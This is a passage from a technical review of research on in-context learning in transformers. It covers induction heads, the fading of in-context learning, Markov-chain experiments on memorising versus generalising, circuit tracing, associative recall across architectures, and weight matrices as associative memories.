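With ten labels, this is 0.21 nats after 100 examples and 0.004 after 10,000. The in-context predictor can't improve indefinitely, because some of its attention always goes to irrelevant labels. If five of eight labels in the context are irrelevant, its loss stays above about 0.19 nats under the illustration's settings. In-weights learning should therefore eventually have the lower loss, starting with the most common classes. As predicted, small transformers lost in-context learning sooner for common classes than for rare ones. When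 the inputs were noisy enough to make memorising unreliable, they didn't lose it at all.

The theory doesn't explain why in-context learning fades when both strategies could solve the task equally well. Reddy saw no fading and suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise a finite training set.

### Rivals that share a layer

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines what replaces in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. Suppose that in training, character X always has the label 24 and Y always has 25. At test time, the context swaps the labels, pairing X with 25 and Y with 24, and the model must label X. Early in training, the model answers 25, as the context implies, but later it answers 24, X's label from training.

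When the label 24 appears in the context, even next to the wrong image, the model chooses correctly between the two labels there 98.7% of the time. It does barely better than chance when 24 is absent, so this isn't ordinary recall. Singh and colleagues call it context-constrained in-weights learning, because the model uses its weights to choose among the labels in the context.

Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it. The first-layer heads start out as previous-token heads, but later in training each token attends mostly to itself. To check this, the experimenters took the second layer from the end of training and put it into earlier versions of the model. Except at the very start of training, these models behaved much as they had with their original second layers. Freezing the first layer stopped the shift from one strategy to the other.

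The shared layer also helps in-context learning get started. When the labels were random in every sequence, so that only in-context learning worked, the network got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the second layer from the finished model. That model had itself gone through an in-context phase, so the experimenters repeated the test with a model trained on data where in-context learning never helped. Its second layer helped only if they took it between roughly 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Before that it hadn't developed enough, and afterwards it was probably too specialised.

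They call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition" and built a small mathematical model of it. The model predicts that in-context learning, which develops faster than the competing strategy, will last if it can also perform as well in the long run. In the image task, it is at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of the same character. When the experimenters put the exact query image in the context, in-context learning no longer faded, and it showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer either. This is strong evidence for their explanation, since it correctly predicted the effect of a change in the data. Small transformers trained on Markov chains can also lose a general strategy with further training.

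### When copying a label isn't enough

In all these tasks, the context contains the answer. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, changed Reddy's task so that an item's label depends on which of three tasks the sequence comes from. The queried item usually isn't among the four examples, so the network has to work out the task, as in the capitals prompt. With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps:

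| Accuracy | What the network uses |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | Only the queried item, whose label it recalls for one of the tasks |
| About 75% | The item and the set of labels in the context, but not which item each label belongs to |
| 100% | The item and the pairings in the context |

The labels in the context can help a network even if it ignores which items they are paired with. Suppose "moth" has the label 3 in one task and 5 in another, and no two items share a label within a task. If 3 appears in the context next to some other item, "moth" can't have the label 3, so the answer is 5. With $K$ items and four examples, this clue appears with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess. Expected accuracy is therefore 79% with eight items and 56% with 32. The accuracy of networks restricted to this circuit matched these predictions almost exactly.

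Because this circuit doesn't use the pairings, shuffling the labels in the context doesn't harm it. Minegishi and colleagues propose that a similar circuit explains why random labels did so little harm to the performance of the language models that Min and colleagues studied. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it by locating such a circuit in a language model and removing it.

In the final stage, the first layer joins each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, so part of the copying circuit also helps the model infer a task. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, but attention within the heads still changed abruptly. A smooth learning curve in a language model therefore doesn't rule out sudden changes in its circuits.

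### How much carries over to text

The training data predict fairly well which strategy a given small network will use, and the circuit explains why in-context learning appears suddenly. But these networks are trained to predict only the last label of each sequence, whereas a language model is trained to predict every token, in text that keeps introducing new names it couldn't have memorised.

In their 2023 fading experiments, Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with token vectors from LLaMA, in 3,200 groups of five, to make the data more like text. Whenever in-context learning appeared, it later faded, and sooner than with images. The sequences still consisted of items and labels, though, and the researchers didn't test language models. They suggest that the many rare words in text may delay fading enough that nobody has noticed it.

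Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. They then put a different city in the prompt, as in "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg", and asked where the person lives. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city. Memorising can therefore override the context in a real language model, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary training has the same effect.

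In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of related examples on real text. They fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and semantic parsing (turning a request into a structured command), with up to five worked examples in each translation prompt. If burstiness alone mattered, the examples most similar to the target would work best.

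Training on random examples taught the models to ignore the context. When a translation test prompt contained a close match, they did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. Training only on similar examples preserved the ability to use a close match, but these models usually did worse when there was none, and they were more likely to copy from irrelevant examples. A mixture gave the best results across the whole range of similarity. Some of its prompts had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones. The mixture also included paraphrases of the target, and removing these lowered accuracy on close matches.

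Malu and colleagues point out that the value of contrast within a prompt doesn't follow from burstiness alone. The image experiments probably hid the importance of contrast, because every bursty sequence also contained three images of an unrelated character. But the models Malu and colleagues used could already learn in context before fine-tuning, so their results show how to preserve that ability, not how it first develops. The results also don't show how often a pattern must recur in ordinary text before an induction head forms. Experiments on repeated word pairs address that question directly.

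## Sequences from Markov chains, where both accounts can be checked

In the image experiments, researchers mostly checked whether a network chose the right label, which it can do with more than one strategy. Markov chains allow a stricter test, because the correct answer at each step is a probability distribution and several ideal predictors have simple formulas. The networks are also small enough for researchers to analyze their circuits. Researchers can therefore test a statistical account and a circuit account on the same network.

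### The setting

Before training, the experimenters draw K Markov chains at random. Each chain is a table that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current one. For each training sequence, they pick one of the K chains and run it for a few hundred steps. They train a small transformer to predict the next state at every position, giving it the states but not the identity of the chain. Sequences almost never repeat, so memorising them would be useless, but the transformer can store the K tables in its weights.

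The chain corresponds to the hidden task in a few-shot prompt. In-context learning here means that the loss falls as the sequence goes on. To see whether a network relies on stored tables, the experimenters test it on sequences from new chains drawn in the same way as the training chains.

### Four ideal predictors

Here a memorising predictor uses the K tables and weights them by Bayes' rule. A generalising predictor uses only the procedure by which the experimenters draw chains, and estimates the probabilities from the sequence. Either kind can use pairs of neighbouring states or just the frequencies of single states, which makes four predictors in all.

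The generalising predictors use the same add-one rule as the urn example. With $C$ possible states and current state $i$, the probability that the next state is $j$ is

$$\text{pairs: } \frac{m_{ij}+1}{m_i+C} \qquad\qquad \text{single states: } \frac{n_j+1}{n+C}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$ so far, $m_i$ is how often anything has followed $i$, and $n_j$ is how often $j$ has occurred among the $n$ states. (The single-state formula is an approximation.)

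Suppose there are two states, and the sequence so far is 1, 1, 1, 2. The network was trained on two chains, one that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and one that stays with probability 0.5. Both are equally likely beforehand.

| Predictor | Calculation | Probability that the next state is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, pairs | The sequence stays, stays, then switches. The chains give this 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so their probabilities become 0.39 and 0.61. | 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.5 = 0.66 |
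| Memorising, single states | Both chains spend half their time in each state, so the frequencies favour neither. | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| Generalising, pairs | Nothing has followed state 2 yet. | (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 0.50 |
| Generalising, single states | State 2 makes up one of the four states so far. | (1 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.33 |

Suppose the sequence comes from a new chain that stays put only 10% of the time. As the sequence gets longer, the generalising pair predictor's estimate of the probability of staying put approaches 0.1. The memorising pair predictor assigns a probability approaching 1 to the 0.5 chain, the closer of its two memorised chains, and so keeps predicting 0.5.

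On familiar chains, the memorising predictor has a large advantage because it only has to identify the chain. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) calculates how the four predictors improve with sequence length for 128 chains of ten states. The memorising pair predictor is close to its best after about 100 states, while the generalising pair predictor needs about 10,000 to do comparably well.

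### From single states to pairs

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new Markov chain for every training sequence, so memorized transition probabilities could not help. They trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks, mostly on chains with two or three states. At first the transformers gave every state the same probability. Then they predicted from the frequencies of single states in the sequence, and later they switched rapidly to using the frequencies of pairs of consecutive states.

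By the end of training, the two layers had formed a statistical induction head. In the sequence 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, it attends from the last 2 to the states that followed the earlier 2s, which are 1, 3 and 1. This gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 and state 3 a probability of 1/3. The ideal predictor gives 1/2 to state 1, 1/3 to state 3 and 1/6 to state 2, but the difference shrinks as the sequence grows. Edelman and colleagues prove that two attention layers with one head each are enough to compute these pair counts.

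The single-state stage seems to slow learning. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that single-state frequencies were no longer useful, the networks learned the pair solution sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain. An analysis of a simplified model predicted that, before reaching the solution, the first layer would favour looking back an odd number of steps, although only looking back one step is useful. Real transformers showed the same preference.

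### How the strategy depends on the number of chains

When every training sequence comes from a new Markov chain, a model has no recurring chains to memorise. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made memorising possible by drawing the training sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains, each with ten states. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states and used two tests to identify the models' strategy.

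One test shuffles the context, which preserves the frequency of each state but destroys the information in pairs of consecutive states. Shuffling should therefore change the predictions only if the network uses those pairs. The other test gives the network a sequence from a new chain and compares its predictions with the transition tables of the training chains and with an equally large set of random tables. If the predictions are closer to the training tables, the network is relying on what it has stored.

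These tests divide the training conditions into four phases, and in each the network's output is closest to one of the four ideal predictors. The network memorises when trained on few chains and generalises when trained on many. As training goes on, it shifts from relying on the frequencies of single states to relying on those of pairs. Early in training, after 839 steps, the error on new chains fell abruptly when the number of training chains reached 64, and above that number the network did almost as well on new chains as on familiar ones.

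At intermediate numbers of training chains, models learned to generalise to new chains and then lost that ability. With 128 chains, an induction head formed after about 600 steps and the error dropped on both training and new chains. The error on new chains then rose again while predictions for the training chains kept improving. Singh and colleagues found a similar fading of in-context learning with images.

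Park and colleagues described each network as a weighted mixture of the four predictors. They fitted the weights only to sequences from the training chains, and the fit was nearly perfect. The same weights predicted how well the network would do on new chains, including the later decline. Performance on new chains fell as the memorising pair predictor gained weight, because that predictor does badly on them. This is good evidence that a shift between strategies causes the decline. But Park and colleagues fitted new weights for every stage of training and every number of chains, so the mixture doesn't explain why the weights change.

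The boundaries between the phases also depend on the network and the data. Making the residual stream vectors four times as long multiplied the number of chains needed for the generalising pair strategy by 16. With two states instead of ten, the tables are so easy to memorise that this strategy almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

### Tracing the circuits

Gibson and colleagues reproduced these phases with sequences of 256 states and then looked for the circuit behind each phase. Their transformer has two layers, each with one attention head and a feed-forward network. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, they could represent the network as a graph of 23 connections, with separate connections into each head's queries, keys and values.

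They cut one connection at a time by replacing what it carried with its average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. The connections with large effects formed a first version of the circuit. They then cut all the other connections at once to check that the circuit could work alone, and added or removed a connection where this test showed the first version was wrong. The first versions needed only small changes, and the final circuits kept much of the network's original performance.

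In the generalising single-state strategy, the first head averages over the whole sequence and the first feed-forward network turns this average into a prediction, essentially without using the current state. The memorising single-state circuit starts with the same average, but both feed-forward networks combine it with the current state to retrieve a stored table.

The generalising pair circuit is a statistical induction head that differs from the textbook version in one way. Its second head gets its queries, keys and values mostly through the first feed-forward network instead of directly from the states and the first head. Both versions do the same calculation, but a researcher who tested only the textbook connections would miss part of the circuit.

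The memorising pair circuit was new. Its first head also attends to the previous state, but its second head doesn't look for matches. It averages over the whole sequence:

$$v = \frac{e(s_0,s_1)+e(s_1,s_2)+\dots+e(s_{n-1},s_n)}{n}, \qquad p = d(v,s_n)$$

The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector $e$. The second head pools these vectors into a summary of the sequence, $v$. The second feed-forward network, $d$, then decodes $v$ and the current state $s_n$ into a prediction $p$. Gibson and colleagues call this an encoder-pool-decoder circuit.

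The encoder needs its first feed-forward network to represent the two states in each pair jointly. If it only added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, it couldn't distinguish the sequences 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. In both, each state comes first in two pairs and second in two pairs, so the sums over all pairs are identical, even though the first sequence switches state at every step and the second at only half of them.

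To test what the summary does, Gibson and colleagues took the summary from a sequence produced by chain B and inserted it into the network while the network was reading a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted according to chain B's table. They also used linear decoders to try to read different kinds of information from the summary. The results suggest that it represents the probability of each stored chain, as Bayes' rule requires, rather than the pair counts. This result is about as close as circuit and statistical accounts have come to describing the same quantity.

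They traced this circuit in a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the traced circuit alone reproduced the behaviour much less well, and many more connections were needed to restore it. Transplanting the summary still worked, so the general scheme probably holds, but the simple circuit leaves out part of what these networks do.

### Why the induction head forms suddenly

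In Reddy's model of the image task, the parts of an induction head make each other more useful, so learning speeds up once it has begun. Gibson and colleagues explain how learning begins when the data come from Markov chains. They reduced the transformer to a model that depends mainly on two numbers, the strength of attention to the previous state ($\delta$) and how strongly the second layer matches the current state ($\beta$). Both are close to zero while the network predicts from single-state frequencies. A rough calculation suggests that increasing either one alone would not help, so training would have no gradient to follow.

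A more careful calculation shows two weak effects that increase both numbers. In a random ten-state chain, the probability of being back in the same state after two steps averages 10.8% instead of 10%, so attending to the previous state helps slightly with predicting the next one. $\beta$ increases because the first head still averages over all earlier states. At positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current state, this average contains slightly more of the current state than elsewhere, and the second layer can use the difference.

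Both pushes weaken in longer sequences. When the network is trained only on its last prediction, the induction head should take time roughly proportional to $N/\log N$ to form, where $N$ is the sequence length. Lengthening the sequence from 256 to 1,024 states would then make it take roughly 3.3 times as long. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the formula in the reduced model and in a transformer without the first feed-forward network. When they removed the two-step effect by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, $\delta$ grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as predicted.

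The theory assumes a simpler training method and positional encoding than those of the transformer whose circuits the researchers traced, and they say it doesn't capture all the effects of the transformer's more complex training and encoding. The explanation of the sudden change is therefore better established for the simplified model than for the full transformer.

### Two thresholds

In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, networks first generalised from pairs when trained on about 94 chains. The researchers trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the networks' random starting weights. Some networks formed an induction head early in training, while the others hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps.

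They attribute this threshold to a race between circuits. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of the predictions of two circuits, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Training increases the weight $\vartheta$ if circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The weight also scales how fast each circuit learns. At $\vartheta = 0.9$, circuit $b$ receives a tenth of the training signal, so a circuit with a small early lead can dominate even if the other would eventually have done better. More chains slow memorisation but hardly affect how soon the induction head forms, so above some number of chains the induction head dominates.

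To test this, the experimenters changed how fast the network learned each of the competing solutions. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous state roughly doubled the threshold, without changing what the network could compute. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second feed-forward network the identity of the chain that produced the sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold. The slowing experiment is cleaner, because supplying the chain's identity solves part of the task and so changes what the network has to learn. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that learning speed determines the threshold.

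Above 94 chains, a network can still go back to memorising if training continues. Gibson and colleagues measured how long this took, from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below the best that the generalising pair predictor can achieve. The delay grew roughly as

$$(K_2^* - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7000$$

so halving the distance to the second threshold, $K_2^*$, makes the delay about four times as long. Beyond the threshold, the network should never go back to memorising.

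They think this threshold reflects how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten, while changing the encoder's depth made little difference. The threshold also rose steeply with the length of the summary vector. So turning a summary into the right table seems to be harder than identifying the chain.

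The evidence for this threshold is weaker than for the first. The figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating a curve fitted to delays at smaller numbers of chains. Extrapolating from the share of chains that the network had memorised gives about 5,000 instead. A network that hasn't memorised the chains by the end of a run might also do so with more training.

### Predicting the strategy without looking inside

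Wurgaft and colleagues, who include Reddy, Park and Lubana, explain the same kind of transition without tracing any circuits. Their account weighs how well each predictor fits the training data against how complex it is. If $w_M$ and $w_G$ are the weights of the memorising and generalising predictors after $t$ training steps, then

$$\log\frac{w_M}{w_G} = \gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\left(S_M^{\,\beta} - S_G^{\,\beta}\right)$$

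$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $S_M$ and $S_G$ measure the complexity of the predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data needed to run each one. The other three quantities, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, come from fitting the formula to networks' outputs. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of matching above.)

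Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 1, the memorising predictor's loss is 0.1 nats lower than the generalising predictor's, and the complexity term is 20. After 10,000 steps, the right-hand side is 10 − 20 = −10, so the network generalises almost completely. The two predictors have equal weight at 40,000 steps, and by 90,000 the network has almost completely switched to memorising. If more tasks doubled the complexity term to 40, the weights would be equal only after 160,000 steps, four times as late. This is why the formula predicts that the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

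The weights closely matched the networks' outputs and also had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with a separate measure of how near each network was to the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this across 72 combinations of feed-forward width, context length and task size. Their account can also predict results for training conditions they left out when fitting it, which the mixture weights of Park and colleagues can't do. The fitted complexity penalty was smaller for wider networks, which agrees with the finding that they memorise more.

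Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test Markov chains. Their formula covers two predictors. They expect that adding the choice between single states and pairs would be straightforward, but they haven't tried it. The formula also leaves out the earliest part of training, and they fitted it only to sequences from training tasks. Its biggest assumption may be that the compressed size of a predictor's code is a good measure of how hard the predictor is for a transformer to learn.

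### The same transition in linear regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a similar transition in few-shot linear regression. Each prompt gives up to 16 pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y$. The input is a list of eight numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The transformer has to predict the output for a new input. A task is one set of eight weights, and the training data contain a fixed number of tasks.

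Here the memorising predictor averages the stored sets of weights according to how well each one fits the examples. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits the weights to the examples and shrinks them towards zero to allow for noise:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here $X$ contains the examples' inputs, $y$ contains their outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

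A version with a single weight shows how the two predictors differ. Suppose the stored weights are 0.5 and 2, the noise variance is 0.25, and the one example has an input of 1 and an output of 1. The memorising predictor estimates the weight at 0.77 and ridge regression at 0.80. On an unfamiliar task like this one, more examples can make the memorising predictor worse. After ten identical examples, it gives 0.5, while ridge regression gives 0.98, close to the weight of 1 that fits the examples exactly.

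With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the memorising predictor. With more, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks, although their training loss was higher than the memorising predictor's. Training the main model on more sequences per task brought it closer to the memorising predictor when there were few tasks, and closer to ridge regression when there were many. The change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the main model, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller transformer.

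The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the range of possible tasks grows far faster. Penalising large weights in the network lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. Enlarging the small transformer raised the threshold, as expected if larger networks memorise more easily.

Raventós and colleagues call generalisation above the threshold non-Bayesian, because the ideal Bayesian predictor for a fixed list of tasks memorises them. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that this depends on the assumptions. Ridge regression is ideal for the wider distribution from which the training tasks came, and a learner that favours simple predictors can reasonably choose it. The two groups agree about what the networks do and differ mainly over which prior to use as the standard.

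They also disagree about the effect of much longer training. Raventós and colleagues trained some small models for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. In the urn experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising, and their formula predicts that memorising eventually wins as long as its loss is lower. The capacity limit that Gibson and colleagues propose would stop this drift permanently. Longer runs could show that a network eventually memorises, but a network that hasn't memorised by the end of a run might still do so later.

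### Where the two accounts part

Gibson and colleagues found that the encoder-pool-decoder circuit can also generalise if the summary vector is long enough to hold the whole transition table and there are enough training chains. The decoder then learns to read the transition probabilities from the vector. The researchers forced the second attention layer of a transformer to attend equally to every position, so it could not form an induction head. With a large enough residual stream, the network still went through all four phases.

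Two networks can therefore both approximate the generalising pair predictor while using different circuits. The statistical account would describe them in the same way. Only examining their circuits would show that disabling the matching of earlier states should ruin one network's predictions but not the other's.

The circuit also matters in the experiment that slowed the learning of attention to the previous state. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does not predict that the threshold should double, because the experiment left the data and the ideal predictors' loss and complexity unchanged. Refitting the formula's three parameters might account for the change afterwards, since they depend partly on how the network learns. But the explanation based on a race between circuits predicted the direction of the change in advance.

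Conversely, induction heads can't explain every case of fading. Wurgaft and colleagues used a one-layer transformer for the urn task, in which the order of the balls carries no information. The model never formed an induction head, but it still generalised first and memorised later. A trade-off between loss and complexity accounts for this case as well as the others. It doesn't explain how training carries out the trade-off, though, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave that question to research on circuits.

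### From chains to text

All these results depend on the number of training tasks, but nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text, a problem that Raventós and colleagues raise. The experiments use a fixed list of unrelated, equally common tasks, whereas kinds of document overlap and some are far more common than others. In the image task, a Zipfian distribution let a single network memorise common classes and use the context for rare ones. A language model could also be above the threshold for some material and below it for the rest, so we can infer little about language models from figures such as 94 and 7,000.

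Markov chains are also designed so that pairs of tokens are enough to predict the next one. Predicting text requires longer sequences, and Gibson and colleagues expect deeper networks to pass through further stages as they learn to use them. They also suggest that large language models gather evidence from the context, pool it into a summary of the task, and then decode that summary. Function-vector heads carry such a summary, but they point out that no one had found a complete circuit for this process in a language model. One test would be whether the summary changes gradually as the examples in a prompt make one task more probable than another.

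Markov chain sequences also repeat more than natural text does. In a sequence of 256 states with ten possible values, each state occurs about 26 times, so a statistical induction head has many occurrences to average over. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and many names and rare words appear only once or twice before the model has to predict what follows them. When a token has appeared only once, counting the pairs that begin with it is the same as recalling what followed it.

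## Associative recall in synthetic tasks and real text

Transformers are better at recalling a pairing that has occurred only once in a passage than several architectures that use less compute. Comparing transformers with these architectures shows how much of ordinary text prediction depends on recall. It is harder to determine what a network does when the pairing in the context contradicts its training data.

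### Several keys and several queries

Older laboratory tests of associative recall list some pairs and ask one question at the end. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, introduced a harder version called multi-query associative recall. At every position, the model has to check whether the current token has appeared before and, if so, output the token that followed it. For example:

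A 4 B 3 C 6 A ? C ? B ?

The answers are 4, 6 and 3, and the matching letters are six, four and eight positions back.

These varying distances are a problem for convolutions, an alternative to attention that needs less compute. A convolution gives each earlier position a weight that depends only on how far back it is, not on which token is there. Gated convolutions also multiply the result, entry by entry, by a transformed copy of the input. This family includes Hyena, H3 and, as Arora and colleagues show, RWKV. They can solve the one-question test perfectly for most sequence lengths. On the multi-query task, with 8,192 possible tokens, two-layer versions scored above 90% only when their vectors had at least as many entries as the sequence had tokens. Two-layer attention models needed only 64 entries at every length tested, up to 512 tokens.

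### Measuring recall in ordinary text

In real text, it is hard to tell whether a model recalled a word from the context or learned the phrase in training. If "of the" occurs twice in a passage, the model could predict the second "the" from training alone. Arora and colleagues used corpus counts to separate the two cases. They counted a token as recalled if it completed a bigram that had already appeared in the passage but had appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the Pile, a large collection of English text.

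They trained models of each type on 10 billion tokens from the Pile and compared perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to guessing between two equally likely tokens. These are the results for models with 125 to 169 million parameters:

| Model | Perplexity, recalled tokens | Perplexity, other tokens | Share of the gap to attention due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
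| Attention | 2.16 | 12.45 | – |
| Hyena | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| RWKV | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| H3 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88% |
| Convolution without gating | 25.62 | 16.46 | 40% |

Hyena's loss on recalled tokens is 0.84 nats higher than attention's. These tokens make up 6.4% of the text, so they raise Hyena's average loss by 0.054 nats, which is about the whole difference between the two models. Across architectures and sizes, recall accounted for 82% of the gap on average. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted recalled tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

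Arora and colleagues also tested this by adding attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution with about 360 million parameters, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the sequence. This closed 85% of the gap on recalled tokens. Adding attention at random positions didn't help, which is good evidence that the missing ability is lookup. The counting rule is still only approximate, because it misses recall of paraphrases and includes some rare bigrams that a model could have guessed from grammar or topic.

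### How much of the gap comes from training

A model can also fail a recall test because its training went badly. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments to check this in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*. They found that attention learned the multi-query task over a wide range of learning rates (how much each training step changes the weights). Hyena and Mamba succeeded only within a narrow range, which a coarse search can miss. The synthetic experiments in *Zoology* used four learning rates per architecture.

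With finer tuning, a two-layer Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its vectors. Hyena also improved, but fell well short of attention when its vectors were small. Results were also sensitive to tuning when models had to copy a whole string, and the shape of the network mattered too. A 150-million-parameter Mamba scored 16% with 24 layers and 100% with 12 wider ones.

These results weaken the claim that recurrent models need vectors as long as the sequence. They don't overturn the 82% figure, because Okpekpe and Orvieto used only synthetic tasks. Better tuning might narrow the gap in language models, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

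Their one-layer models also test the circuit account. Attention alone scored 2%, as expected if recall requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Adding a short convolution, which mixes in neighbouring tokens, raised accuracy to 99%, and applying it only to the keys was enough. Olsson and colleagues had obtained a similar effect by blending each key with the previous one. One-layer Mamba scored 99%, and 98% without its built-in convolution, so its core recurrence can recall pairs without an induction head.

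The one-layer attention model's loss also had a bump like the one seen when induction heads form in deeper models, but its accuracy didn't improve. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect the bump reflects a failed attempt to form the circuit. A bump in the loss alone doesn't show that a working induction head has formed.

### Pairs from the corpus and pairs from the sequence

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task that requires both recall and corpus statistics. In each 256-character sequence, most characters follow one another with the same bigram probabilities as in Shakespeare. However, a few "trigger" characters are each always followed by one particular character, drawn at random for that sequence. For example, "a" might always be followed by "k" in one sequence and by "w" in the next. The model can't infer the successor the first time a trigger appears,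 but it can recall it afterwards.

Two-layer transformers predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and with 95% accuracy when the triggers varied. One-layer transformers reached about 55%. The two-layer models learned the Shakespeare bigrams quickly and formed an induction head more slowly.

To see what caused the delay, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network and froze parts of it early in training. The matrix that turns the induction head's output into a prediction had to learn first. It can learn while the untrained attention still averages the whole sequence, because that average always includes the trigger's successor. The second layer then learned to match triggers, and the first layer learned to attend to the previous character. The networks in Reddy's experiments likewise learned to guess among the labels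 in the context before they learned to pick the right one.

The in-context mechanism formed more slowly when the data had fewer triggers, when the triggers were rare characters, or when they varied between sequences. When the training successors followed Shakespeare's bigram probabilities instead of being equally likely, the model was less accurate on unusual successors.

### How a matrix stores pairs

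Bietti and colleagues describe each weight matrix in this network as an associative memory. To store the pair "input vector $u$, output vector $v$", one adds the outer product $vu^\top$, a grid whose entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is $v_r u_c$. A matrix that stores many pairs is a weighted sum:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between input $i$ and output $j$. The score for an output is $v_j^\top W u_i$.

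Suppose the vectors have two entries. The inputs are moth = (1, 0) and fern = (0, 1), and the outputs are lamp = (0.6, 0.8) and cup = (0.8, −0.6). Storing moth–lamp and fern–cup gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W$ by moth returns (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly lamp. Retrieval is perfect because the two inputs are at right angles. Two dimensions have no room for a third such direction, so a new pair has to overlap with the old ones. Let oak = (0.8, 0.6) and pin = (1, 0). The scores when the input is moth are then:

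| Stored in the matrix | lamp | cup | pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| moth–lamp, fern–cup | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus oak–pin | 1.48 | 0.64 | 1.40 |
| The same, with oak–pin twice as strong | 1.96 | 1.28 | 2.20 |

With three equally strong pairs, lamp only just wins. If oak–pin is twice as strong, moth retrieves the wrong word.

Using vectors with more entries reduces this interference. Two random vectors with $d$ entries typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.125 for 64 entries and 0.03 for 1,024. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as stored if its own score beats all the others. A $d \times d$ matrix can store at most $d$ pairs if all the vectors must be at right angles, but the limit is close to $d^2$ if the vectors are random.

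How much of this capacity training uses depends on the data and the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. Kim and colleagues assume that pair frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, so a few pairs are very common. In their theory, one training step stores the most common pairs, up to about the $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$-th with ordinary gradient descent and the $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$-th with Muon, a newer optimiser. For $d = 1{,}024$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, that is about 10 pairs with gradient descent and 10,000 with Muon, ignoring logarithmic factors. Corpus frequencies therefore predict the order in which a matrix stores pairs better than how many it will hold.

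In the trigger task, three such memories make up the induction head:

- The first layer's attention matrix pairs each position with the one before it.
- The second layer's attention matrix pairs each trigger with the copy of it that the previous-token head writes.
- The output matrix pairs each character with its own output vector.

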